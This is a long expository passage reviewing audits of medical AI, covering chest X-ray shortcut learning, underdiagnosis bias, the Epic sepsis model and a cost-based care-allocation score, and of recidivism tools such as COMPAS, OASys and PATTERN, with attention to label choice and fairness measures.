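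A network that can infer race might use it when diagnosing disease, and a hospital couldn't prevent this by leaving race out of the inputs. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on large public X-ray collections for *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They counted how often the models output "no finding" for someone whose label recorded an illness. This happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for those with low incomes. If a hospital used such a model to sort X-rays, these patients would wait longer for a radiologist.

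The cause of these gaps is disputed. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that mistakes in the labels, or differences in how the datasets sampled each group, could also produce them. The labels came from software that read radiologists' reports, so if the reports are less accurate for some patients, the test can't separate the model's errors from the radiologists'. This objection weakens the claim that the models caused the gaps, but it gives hospitals little reassurance, because a model trained on skewed reports would reproduce the skew.

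### Whether newer models still do this

The networks that Zech and DeGrave studied are old and small. Zech and colleagues also shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, which discards fine detail in the lungs and may make a network more dependent on crude clues. The networks' error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a product on sale in 2026 works.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports the same underlying problem in a newer type of model, which learns from X-rays paired with written reports instead of a fixed list of labels. Across five datasets, the model missed illness in disadvantaged groups more often than board-certified radiologists did, with the highest rates in combined groups such as Black women. The comparison with radiologists makes this result more convincing than the 2021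 one, though the main model tested dated from 2022.

General-purpose models use a different kind of shortcut. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from medical exam questions. The leading models of the time still often chose the right answer, presumably from the wording or because their training data included similar questions. A high score on such an exam therefore doesn't prove that a model can read a scan.

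Developers still treat shortcuts as a practical obstacle. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents free software for checking X-ray collections before training. It cites shortcut learning as a major reason so few COVID-19 imaging models were fit for clinical use, and adds that more data does not necessarily help. That fits the results from Mount Sinai and the NIH, where the problem came from how the images were combined.

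### Counting a missed case 99 times as heavily

Even with sound data, the way developers build a hospital's purpose into training can undermine that purpose. Missing a case of pneumonia is usually much worse than raising a false alarm, so developers often weight missed cases more heavily in training. Autor, Caplin and colleagues found in *Misaligned by Design* (2025) that this can produce a worse detector, even by the developers' own measure.

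The loss is the penalty that training reduces. Its standard form is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. If the patient has pneumonia, the penalty is 0.69 when the model assigned pneumonia a probability of 50 percent, and 4.6 when it assigned 1 percent. A developer who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm can multiply the penalty by 99 whenever the patient has pneumonia.

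The alternative is to train with the standard penalty and adjust the output afterwards. When there are only two possible answers, the adjustment changes an ordinary probability *q* to 99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*). A 1 percent chance of pneumonia becomes 50 percent, 10 percent becomes 92 percent, and 50 percent becomes 99 percent. The adjusted output reaches 50 percent at the right point, because someone who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should act when the actual chance of pneumonia is above 1 percent.

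Autor and colleagues compared weighted training with ordinary training followed by adjustment on 91,324 chest X-rays from the NIH collection, using the same 121-layer network and five training runs for each method. They scored both methods on new images using the weighted penalty that weighted training is meant to reduce. The average loss was 0.805 for weighted training and 0.749 for ordinary training with later adjustment, about 7 percent lower. The worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best of the five weighted ones. Without the adjustment, ordinary training did worse than weighted training.

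Autor and colleagues' explanation is that a model has two tasks. It must choose what to report, given what it can tell about a patient, and it must learn to tell patients apart better. A weight of 99 suits the first task because it leads the model to report pneumonia on slight suspicion, as it should. But the same weight interferes with learning. Under weighting, the best output is 92 percent for a patient with a 10 percent chance of pneumonia and 99 percent for a patient with a 50 percent chance. These outputs are so close that the model gains little by learning to distinguish the two patients. If the penalty counted only missed pneumonia, the model would learn to report pneumonia for everyone and would learn nothing from the images.

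The arithmetic supports this, but the effect is much weaker for low-risk patients. The calculation assumes two possible answers and pneumonia in 3 of every 1,000 images, as in the training data. It also scales the penalties as Autor and colleagues did, so that a model that reports the base rate for everyone has the same loss under both methods. Weighting then cuts the reward for separating two equally large groups, with risks of 10 percent and 50 percent, by more than 95 percent. For groups with risks of 0.1 percent and 1 percent, it cuts the reward by only about a fifth. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Since pneumonia is so rare in these images, most patients probably have a low risk, and the weaker incentive may explain only part of the difference between the two methods.

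Another, simpler explanation is that accidental features of a few images may have distorted what the network learned, since about 200 pneumonia images carried 99 times the normal weight in a training set of some 64,000. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical account because it predicts that ordinary training would do better even without adjusting the network's output, and it did not. The simpler explanation could still be right, because a network could learn more from evenly weighted images and still need its output adjusted.

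Later adjustment reduced the loss by about 6 percent for collapsed lung, 4 percent for an enlarged heart and 1 percent for infiltration, a cloudy area in the lung. When Autor and colleagues scored the final diagnoses instead of the probabilities, adjustment still helped for pneumonia (0.309 against 0.292, where higher is better) but made no difference for an enlarged heart or infiltration. Three of the four researchers had earlier found only small effects in models with two possible answers. The result is a reason to compare both methods, but it doesn't prove that weighting always fails. Later adjustment also has a practical advantage, because two hospitals that disagree about how bad a false alarm is can use the same model with different weights.

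### Making a model agree with clinicians

A developer can also build medical knowledge into a model. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did so for prostate cancer in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using US records of 85,432 men treated with surgery or radiation. The model predicted whether a patient would be alive ten years later. Its AUC was 0.77, but its predicted chance of survival sometimes rose as the cancer stage got worse, all else equal.

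The researchers asked five clinicians which facts should always count against survival. After further discussion with one specialist, they settled on nine, including age, tumour stage and other illnesses. They retrained the model so that a higher value of any of the nine could never raise the predicted chance of survival. The AUC was still 0.77. With only 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained model was more accurate than the original, and with larger samples the two were equal. Vallon and colleagues attribute this to underspecification, meaning that many models can fit the same data with equal overall accuracy but make different predictions for individual patients. Developers can therefore choose one that makes medical sense without losing accuracy.

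When the researchers reversed the nine constraints, accuracy fell at every sample size, so they couldn't have imposed just any rule. This also shows a limit of the method, because the clinicians' beliefs about prostate cancer agreed with the records, whereas clinicians' beliefs about pneumonia did not. A model forced to treat asthma as dangerous would probably look less accurate on the pneumonia records, and a developer who accepted only constraints that didn't reduce measured accuracy would reject the one that patients needed.

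For 216 patients, six clinicians in the study saw which facts had contributed most to each of the two models' predictions, and picked the model they thought was better. They chose the constrained model 47.7 percent of the time, no better than chance. The odds of choosing it rose as the difference between the models grew, a finding emphasized in the study's abstract. Each model had trained on only 400 patients, but the result still casts doubt on the idea that a specialist will spot a badly behaved model from its explanations of single cases.

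Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, propose a stricter check that doesn't rely on inspection by a clinician. For each patient with a symptom that doctors consider enough for a diagnosis on its own, a program looks for a set of other facts that would by themselves guarantee the same output from the model. If it finds one, they count the model as misaligned for that patient, even though the diagnosis is correct. This seems too strict, because a patient may have two independent signs of heart disease, and a model that could reach the diagnosis from either is arguably safer than one that needs a particular sign. The check is more useful when the other facts have no medical meaning, such as the type of scanner.

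### Outcomes missing from the records

The labels in the X-ray studies are uncertain. Zech and colleagues' labels for Mount Sinai came from software that counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms as well as from the image, so even if a model matched every label, we would not know how many of those patients had pneumonia.

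A model can also do well in tests on stored images and still fail the patients it is meant to help. Many NIH patients whose X-rays show a collapsed lung have already been treated with a chest tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Other hospitals use the same treatment, so the network could do well on their images too. But it might miss an emergency patient whose lung has just collapsed and who has no tube yet.

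The most important gap comes from selective labels. To decide who could safely go home, a hospital would need to know what happens to asthma patients after it sends them home. The pneumonia records hold few such cases because doctors thought sending these patients home was too dangerous. Researchers could fill the gap by assigning some patients to home care at random, but Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to vary treatment just to get cleaner data.

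## Audits of medical models in use

Once a hospital uses a model, researchers can compare the scores it gave real patients with what later happened to them. Such an audit tests the product the hospital bought on the hospital's own patients, whereas most of the studies of stored X-rays tested networks that the researchers had built themselves. The two most influential audits in medicine examined a score that picked patients for extra care and an alarm for sepsis. In both cases, the label reflected both how ill patients were and what the health system had done for them.

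### Choosing patients by predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose who gets one. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that one such product had given patients at a large academic hospital, along with the product's inputs, the label it was trained to predict and the patients' later records. Their paper doesn't name the product, but others have identified it as ImpactPro, the cost-based tool mentioned earlier. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

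The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically referred patients who scored above the 97th percentile to the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider it for patients above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score.

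The product did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5 percent, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, and distrust of the health system.

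Ranking patients by a perfect forecast of cost can still put them in the wrong order of need. In an invented example, each chronic illness costs $3,000 a year to treat properly, and patient A receives only 40 percent of the treatment she needs because she can't get to the clinic.

| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Share of needed care received | Cost next year (forecast and actual) | Rank by cost | Rank by illness |
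|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40% | $6,000 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 100% | $12,000 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 100% | $9,000 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 100% | $3,000 | 4 | 4 |

If the programme has two places, they go to B and C. But A is the sickest of the four, and the programme could help her get the care she lacks.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of inputs, but with a different label for each. When the label was total cost, 14.1 percent of the patients in the top 3 percent were Black. The share was 21.0 percent when the label was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3 percent accounted for 12.1 percent of all spending, against 16.5 percent for the total-cost model.

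The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing only the model's label, to one that combined health and cost, cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. People often quote that increase as the effect of fixing the bias, but none of the retrained models came close to 46.5 percent.

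The doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct the low share of Black patients selected. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the Black share to 26.9 percent.

This product allocated care and did not diagnose anyone, but the same mechanism applies to diagnosis. A diagnosis is recorded only if the patient reaches a doctor who orders the right test and writes down the result. A model trained on such records can wrongly classify people who are seldom tested as healthy. Epic's sepsis model had a related fault.

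### The Epic sepsis model

Epic developed its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters and released the first version in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that gives every inpatient a new score several times an hour. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

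The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18 percent) and missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67 percent). It caught the other 843, for a positive predictive value of 12 percent. In about 660 of these, the patient had received antibiotics in time anyway. An alert might have made a difference in the remaining 183, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

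In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had labelled sepsis cases. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought this definition was of little use to a hospital or a patient, but he didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

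Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team but not ward doctors and nurses, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That can't explain the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and with a higher threshold the model would have missed even more than the 67 percent of cases it did miss. Epic argued more convincingly that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, which is the alarm's purpose. Whether finding these patients justifies almost 7,000 alerts depends on how many nurses a hospital has available to respond.

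Another weakness in the model's accuracy was that its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this problem label leakage. A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders blood cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics before the patient meets the formal criteria. These orders go into the record, and the model's inputs included antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital by counting only the scores produced before certain points in each stay.

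| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before those criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The University of Michigan (2024) concluded in its summary that such tools do not yet seem to extract more information from patient data than clinicians do.

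Doctors' suspicions probably explain only part of the last drop. Less information is available early in a hospital stay, and the score of a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But the score of Epic's model fell further, as one would expect if it had been relying on those orders.

Records from other hospitals gave similar results. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that most need a good alarm.

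Epic replied in 2024 that organisations using the model had reported 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis, and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Epic's figures don't contradict the audits, because a poor predictor might still save lives if its alerts get a nurse to the bedside sooner. Randomised trials are better suited to testing whether the alerts help patients.

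### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the regression with a large set of decision trees, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. It also adopted an international consensus definition called Sepsis-3 as the label, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

Three evaluations of the new version appeared in 2026. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues studied four health systems that were using it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran it silently, with scores hidden from clinicians, at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues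 also ran it silently, at three hospitals around Boston, but did not retrain it on local records.

| Evaluation | Encounters | AUC | Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

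The new version outperformed the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues kept the old version running in the background, and its AUC on the same patients was between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version also passed the check that the old one had failed. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered a test or treatment for sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found more mixed results. The AUC did not drop when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

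The high AUCs are also partly due to easy cases. At Mass General Brigham, 68 percent of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, where it is harder to tell who has sepsis, the AUC was 0.75.

How researchers count the scores matters even more. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the usual method keeps only each patient's highest. Tuttle and colleagues instead checked every hour whether a high recent score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours to spare their staff. When the researchers simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later true ones. These results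 may be unusually poor, since Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when they tested whether individual scores from locally retrained versions predicted sepsis within four hours. But nurses respond to individual alerts, so the hourly figures are closer to what they experience.

The new label still depends on what clinicians do, because a patient counts as a Sepsis-3 case in the records only after having a culture and antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out anyone with sepsis whom nobody treated. If the model and the staff both miss the same patient, the audit counts that as a correct negative. The alerts at their four health systems could also have prompted clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a case, making the model look more accurate. However, sepsis rates there did not change after the new version was introduced.

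The label may come too late as well. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a tidy summary than on a busy ward. Even so, at two of the four health systems in the 2026 study, the typical correct alert came less than 5 hours before onset, so an alert that counts as early under the label may still come after a doctor would have wanted to act.

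### Recalls and incident reports

Most AI devices do not get audits this thorough, and the public evidence of problems after they go on sale consists of recalls and incident reports. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) compared 950 devices on the FDA's list with the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3 percent) accounted for 182 recalls, of which 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices that reach the market by the same route.

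Lee and colleagues sorted the devices by whether their FDA summaries reported a trial that followed patients forward, a test on past data, or no clinical validation at all. Devices with no validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Among recalled devices, the share with no validation was 40 percent for private companies, 78 percent for established public companies and 97 percent for smaller public ones. The study doesn't give the share for all 950 devices, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how likely a given product is to have been clinically tested. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

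The link between missing tests and recalls is less certain than the first study suggests. In another count, 43 of the 903 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024 had been recalled. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a 39 percent higher recall rate, but the plausible range ran from 16 percent lower to about three and a half times as high. Devices that already appeared in a collection of incident reports had roughly four times the recall rate of those that did not, again with a very wide range. If that link is real, regulators could use incident reports as an early warning.

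Recalls are a poor measure of misalignment. A company recalls a product only after someone notices a fault, and a recall may only mean a software update. When a model accurately predicts the wrong label, there is no malfunction to report. Epic supplied its sepsis model without FDA clearance, so the model's failures would not appear in these recall figures.

### Missed diagnoses that nobody records

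Sepsis is one of the easier conditions to audit, because patients the alarm misses get visibly worse in a hospital bed. In *AI on AI*, Rastall, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins, contrasts this with a stroke that an emergency doctor mistakes for inner ear disease. The patient goes home without a brain scan. Unless they return to the same hospital and somebody connects the two visits, the record still shows a correct diagnosis of inner ear disease. If the patient has a second stroke and goes to another hospital, or dies at home, the first hospital may never find out.

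A model trained on those records can't distinguish missed strokes from real ear disease. If it sends similar patients home, its mistakes will match the labels, and an audit that uses the same records will count them as successes. Rastall calls these "silent failures" and argues that a model trained on ordinary records can never be more accurate than the health system that produced them. This claim is slightly too strong, since random mistakes average out, but it holds for mistakes that doctors keep making about the same kind of patient. Rastall proposes building datasets in which researchers verify each diagnosis by following patients for years and across several health systems, which is slow and expensive.

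Rastall also writes that doctors quickly noticed the sepsis model's failures. Even if they did, Epic reported in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan audit, that more than 100 organisations still used the original version. It reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

### What an audit needs a comparison group to settle

An audit can show that a score was wrong about patients, but its records cover only the care they received. We can't tell from them how many of the 183 slowly treated patients in Michigan would have recovered sooner if a nurse had seen an alert. The cost study has the same limit. It found that the programme passed over sicker people, but health systems only assume that the sickest benefit most from extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the patients who would benefit most from the programme requires estimating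 its effect on each patient, which forecasts of cost or illness don't do.

Improved outcomes after a hospital installs a model are just as hard to interpret. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 sepsis patients die in the year before it switches on an alarm. The next year, the alarm leads doctors to test more people and diagnose 250 additional mild cases, in patients who would have recovered anyway. The death rate falls from 10 percent to 8 percent, although 100 patients still die.

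## Audits of risk scores used in sentencing and parole

Researchers audit a reoffending score much as they audit a sepsis alarm, by comparing people's scores with what happened to them afterwards. The best-known audit examined COMPAS in Florida. People cite it in arguments about sentencing and parole, but it covers only pretrial scores.

### COMPAS in Broward County

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two cases of petty theft. COMPAS rated an 18-year-old Black woman high risk after she took a child's bicycle and scooter. It rated a 41-year-old white man low risk after he shoplifted tools, although he had already served five years for armed robbery. Over the next two years, she faced no new charges, and he went to prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

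ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters collected thousands of cases to measure how often the tool errs. The Broward County sheriff supplied the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. The reporters discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, because the county mainly uses COMPAS to decide who stays in jail before trial. They matched the remaining 11,757 people to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found matching errors in just under 4 percent.

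COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more (medium or high risk) as a prediction of reoffending. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The final error tables covered 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
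| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest, among those flagged (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed the conclusion that the tool was biased. It relied on figures like those in the last row (Barenstein, 2019, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*) to argue that a given score meant about the same risk whatever the defendant's race.

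ProPublica and Northpointe calculated their rates over different sets of defendants. ProPublica's rates matter most to a defendant who would not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged. Northpointe's matter to a judge who has a defendant's score and wants to know how likely that defendant is to reoffend. Mathematicians later proved that an imperfect score can't equalise both kinds of rate across groups whose reoffending rates differ.

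ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also contains a mistake. It misinterprets likelihood ratios, which divide the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags by the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but its own table shows that 59 percent of these white defendants reoffended, compared with 63 percent of the Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag adds to the base rate, which in this sample was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white ones.

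Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positives by merging medium and high scores. The reporters had already tried counting only high scores. By that measure, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk.

Barenstein, an economist, found an error in the data that both sides had missed. The court records ended in April 2016, so nobody scored after April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica removed these later defendants if they had no new arrest but kept the 998 who had one. As a result, the two-year reoffending rate in the data was 45.1 percent instead of the correct 36.2 percent.

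The correction barely changes the racial gap in error rates. The false positive rates stay the same because all 998 people had a new arrest, and those rates are calculated only from people who did not. But the positive predictive values fall to 55 percent for Black defendants and 49 percent for white defendants, so about half of the people COMPAS flagged had no new arrest. Many researchers have since tested fairness methods on the uncorrected file.

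### Lay people and a two-feature formula

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether COMPAS predicts better than people with no training. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of defendants from ProPublica's file, giving sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time.

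The researchers also built a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions. It was right 67 percent of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that COMPAS uses more than a hundred pieces of information.

In Barenstein's corrected data, COMPAS classifies 65.8 percent of defendants correctly, only two percentage points more than a rule that rated everyone low risk. The scores still carry some information, because defendants with high scores reoffend more often than those with low ones.

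Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with 64 percent accuracy for people and 65 percent for COMPAS. They suspected that the original set-up had helped participants by telling them after every guess whether they were right, which judges rarely find out. Also, nearly half of the defendants had reoffended, so participants who predicted reoffending too often lost little accuracy.

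The researchers therefore asked participants about violent crime, but only 11 percent of the same defendants had a new arrest for a violent offense. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, no better than predicting that nobody would be arrested for one. Participants who got feedback were right 83 percent of the time. Those without feedback were right only 60 percent of the time, because they kept predicting violence even though the researchers had told them how rare it was.

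Rankings give a fairer comparison. Lin and colleagues also had records of 1,954 people on probation whom officials had scored with another tool, the LSI-R. They gave participants extra facts, including some about work and drinking. The half that participants considered riskiest contained 58 percent of those who later returned to jail or prison, compared with about 50 percent for a random half. The half with the highest LSI-R scores contained 74 percent, and the half ranked riskiest by a formula the researchers fitted contained 80 percent.

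Dressel and Farid's finding about people therefore seems to depend on feedback, short descriptions and a high base rate. Their finding about COMPAS's complexity holds up better, because Lin and colleagues' simple formula also beat COMPAS on the original question (68 percent against 65). Neither team tested judges or parole board members.

The dispute matters in practice because American courts can exclude expert testimony that only tells jurors what they could work out for themselves. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators have used the 2018 result to argue that statistical instruments are no more accurate than lay people.

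### Arrest, conviction and return to prison

In most of these figures, an arrest counts as a crime. Other audits count other events, and no two of the main audits define a crime in quite the same way.

| Audit | What counts as reoffending | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Broward County | New arrest | 2 years |
| OASys, England and Wales | Conviction or formal caution | 2 years, plus about 2 more for the courts to finish |
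| PATTERN, US federal prisons | New arrest or return to federal custody | 1, 2 and 3 years |
| New York parole study | Any arrest; separately, arrest for a violent felony | 3 years |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | New crime for which the person enters prison | 5 years |

An audit that uses arrests to measure reoffending misses unreported crimes and counts innocent people who are arrested. It can also hide a tool's mistakes. If the police arrest members of one group more readily, some members whom the tool wrongly predicted would reoffend will be arrested anyway, and the audit will count those predictions as correct.

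Arrest records are a more biased measure of some crimes than of others. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, cite evidence that drug possession is policed unequally. Comparisons with victim surveys suggest that racial gaps in arrests for violence mostly reflect who commits it. Arrests for violence are therefore the better label, but they are much rarer and so harder to predict. In Broward County, only 20 percent of the people COMPAS flagged for violence were later arrested for a violent crime.

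Counting only convictions as reoffending excludes arrests that the courts reject, but it also misses guilty people whose cases collapse, and researchers must wait years for verdicts. Counting only returns to prison is narrower still, since it leaves out anyone who gets a fine or a community sentence. It can also include people who have not reoffended since release. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, explain that courts are sometimes so slow that a person leaves prison and then goes back for a crime committed before the first sentence.

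### The official reviews of OASys and PATTERN

Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, checked the OASys formulas for the Ministry of Justice. They followed people who started on probation in the second half of 2018 and compared the predicted rates of reoffending with the actual ones. They also measured how well each formula ranked people, using a close relative of AUC. (Singh and Castillo list OASys among the tools that use arrests, but the ministry's report defines reoffending by convictions and cautions.)

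| Formula in use | What it predicts | Predicted rate against actual rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGRS3 | Any reoffending | Close | Good |
| OVP1 | Violence | Close | Acceptable |
| RSR, violence part | Serious non-sexual violence | Close | Good |
| OSP/C | Sexual offences involving contact | Much too low | Acceptable |
| OSP/I | Offences involving indecent images of children | Too low | Excellent |
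| RSR, total | All serious reoffending | Slightly too low | Good |

The formula for indecent images ranks people by risk better than any other in the table, but its percentages are too low. A prison could safely use it to decide whom to treat first, but an officer who takes the percentage literally will underestimate the risk. The ministry commissioned further work on both sexual-offence formulas.

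Developers fitted the general formula, OGRS3, to cases from early 2002, and it does not account for how long someone has gone without reoffending since release. The ministry built better formulas that do, but never introduced them because of what the report calls operational resource pressures.

Craik and colleagues analyse their results by age, gender, ethnicity and disability. But the headline ratings compare average predicted and actual reoffending across everyone, and these averages can match even when a formula predicts too much reoffending for one group and too little for another. Women with a record of sexual offending get no individual score for their risk of sexual reoffending. The ministry instead adds 1 in 193 to their total, the rate it found among such women when it built the tool.

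One of the reviewers, Philip Howard, had developed several of the formulas under review. A 2013 survey of 19 American tools, cited by ProPublica, also found that developers had frequently tested their own products. The US government hired outside consultants to check PATTERN, and their first review found errors in its scoring and coding that led the Department of Justice to rebuild it.

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the fourth in this series, covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. Consultants scored them afterwards from their records. Within three years, 44.8 percent had been arrested again or returned to federal custody, and 17.2 percent had been arrested for violence. The tool, PATTERN, had an AUC between 0.745 and 0.776. ProPublica got about 0.66 for COMPAS on a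 similar measure, but the two populations differ too much for a direct comparison.

The consultants also found that PATTERN's general score overpredicts reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, who reoffend more often at the same score. PATTERN therefore fails the standard Northpointe had used to defend COMPAS, that a score means the same risk in every group. A Black prisoner with the same chance of a new arrest as a white prisoner in the low category can fall into the medium category and lose the use of time credits.

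The Department of Justice has already moved the category cut-offs, which reduced the effect. The Bureau of Prisons is also working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a label based on new convictions, with no set completion date. This may not help, because if Black people's arrests lead to conviction less often than white people's, the overprediction would grow under the new label unless the developers also changed the weights.

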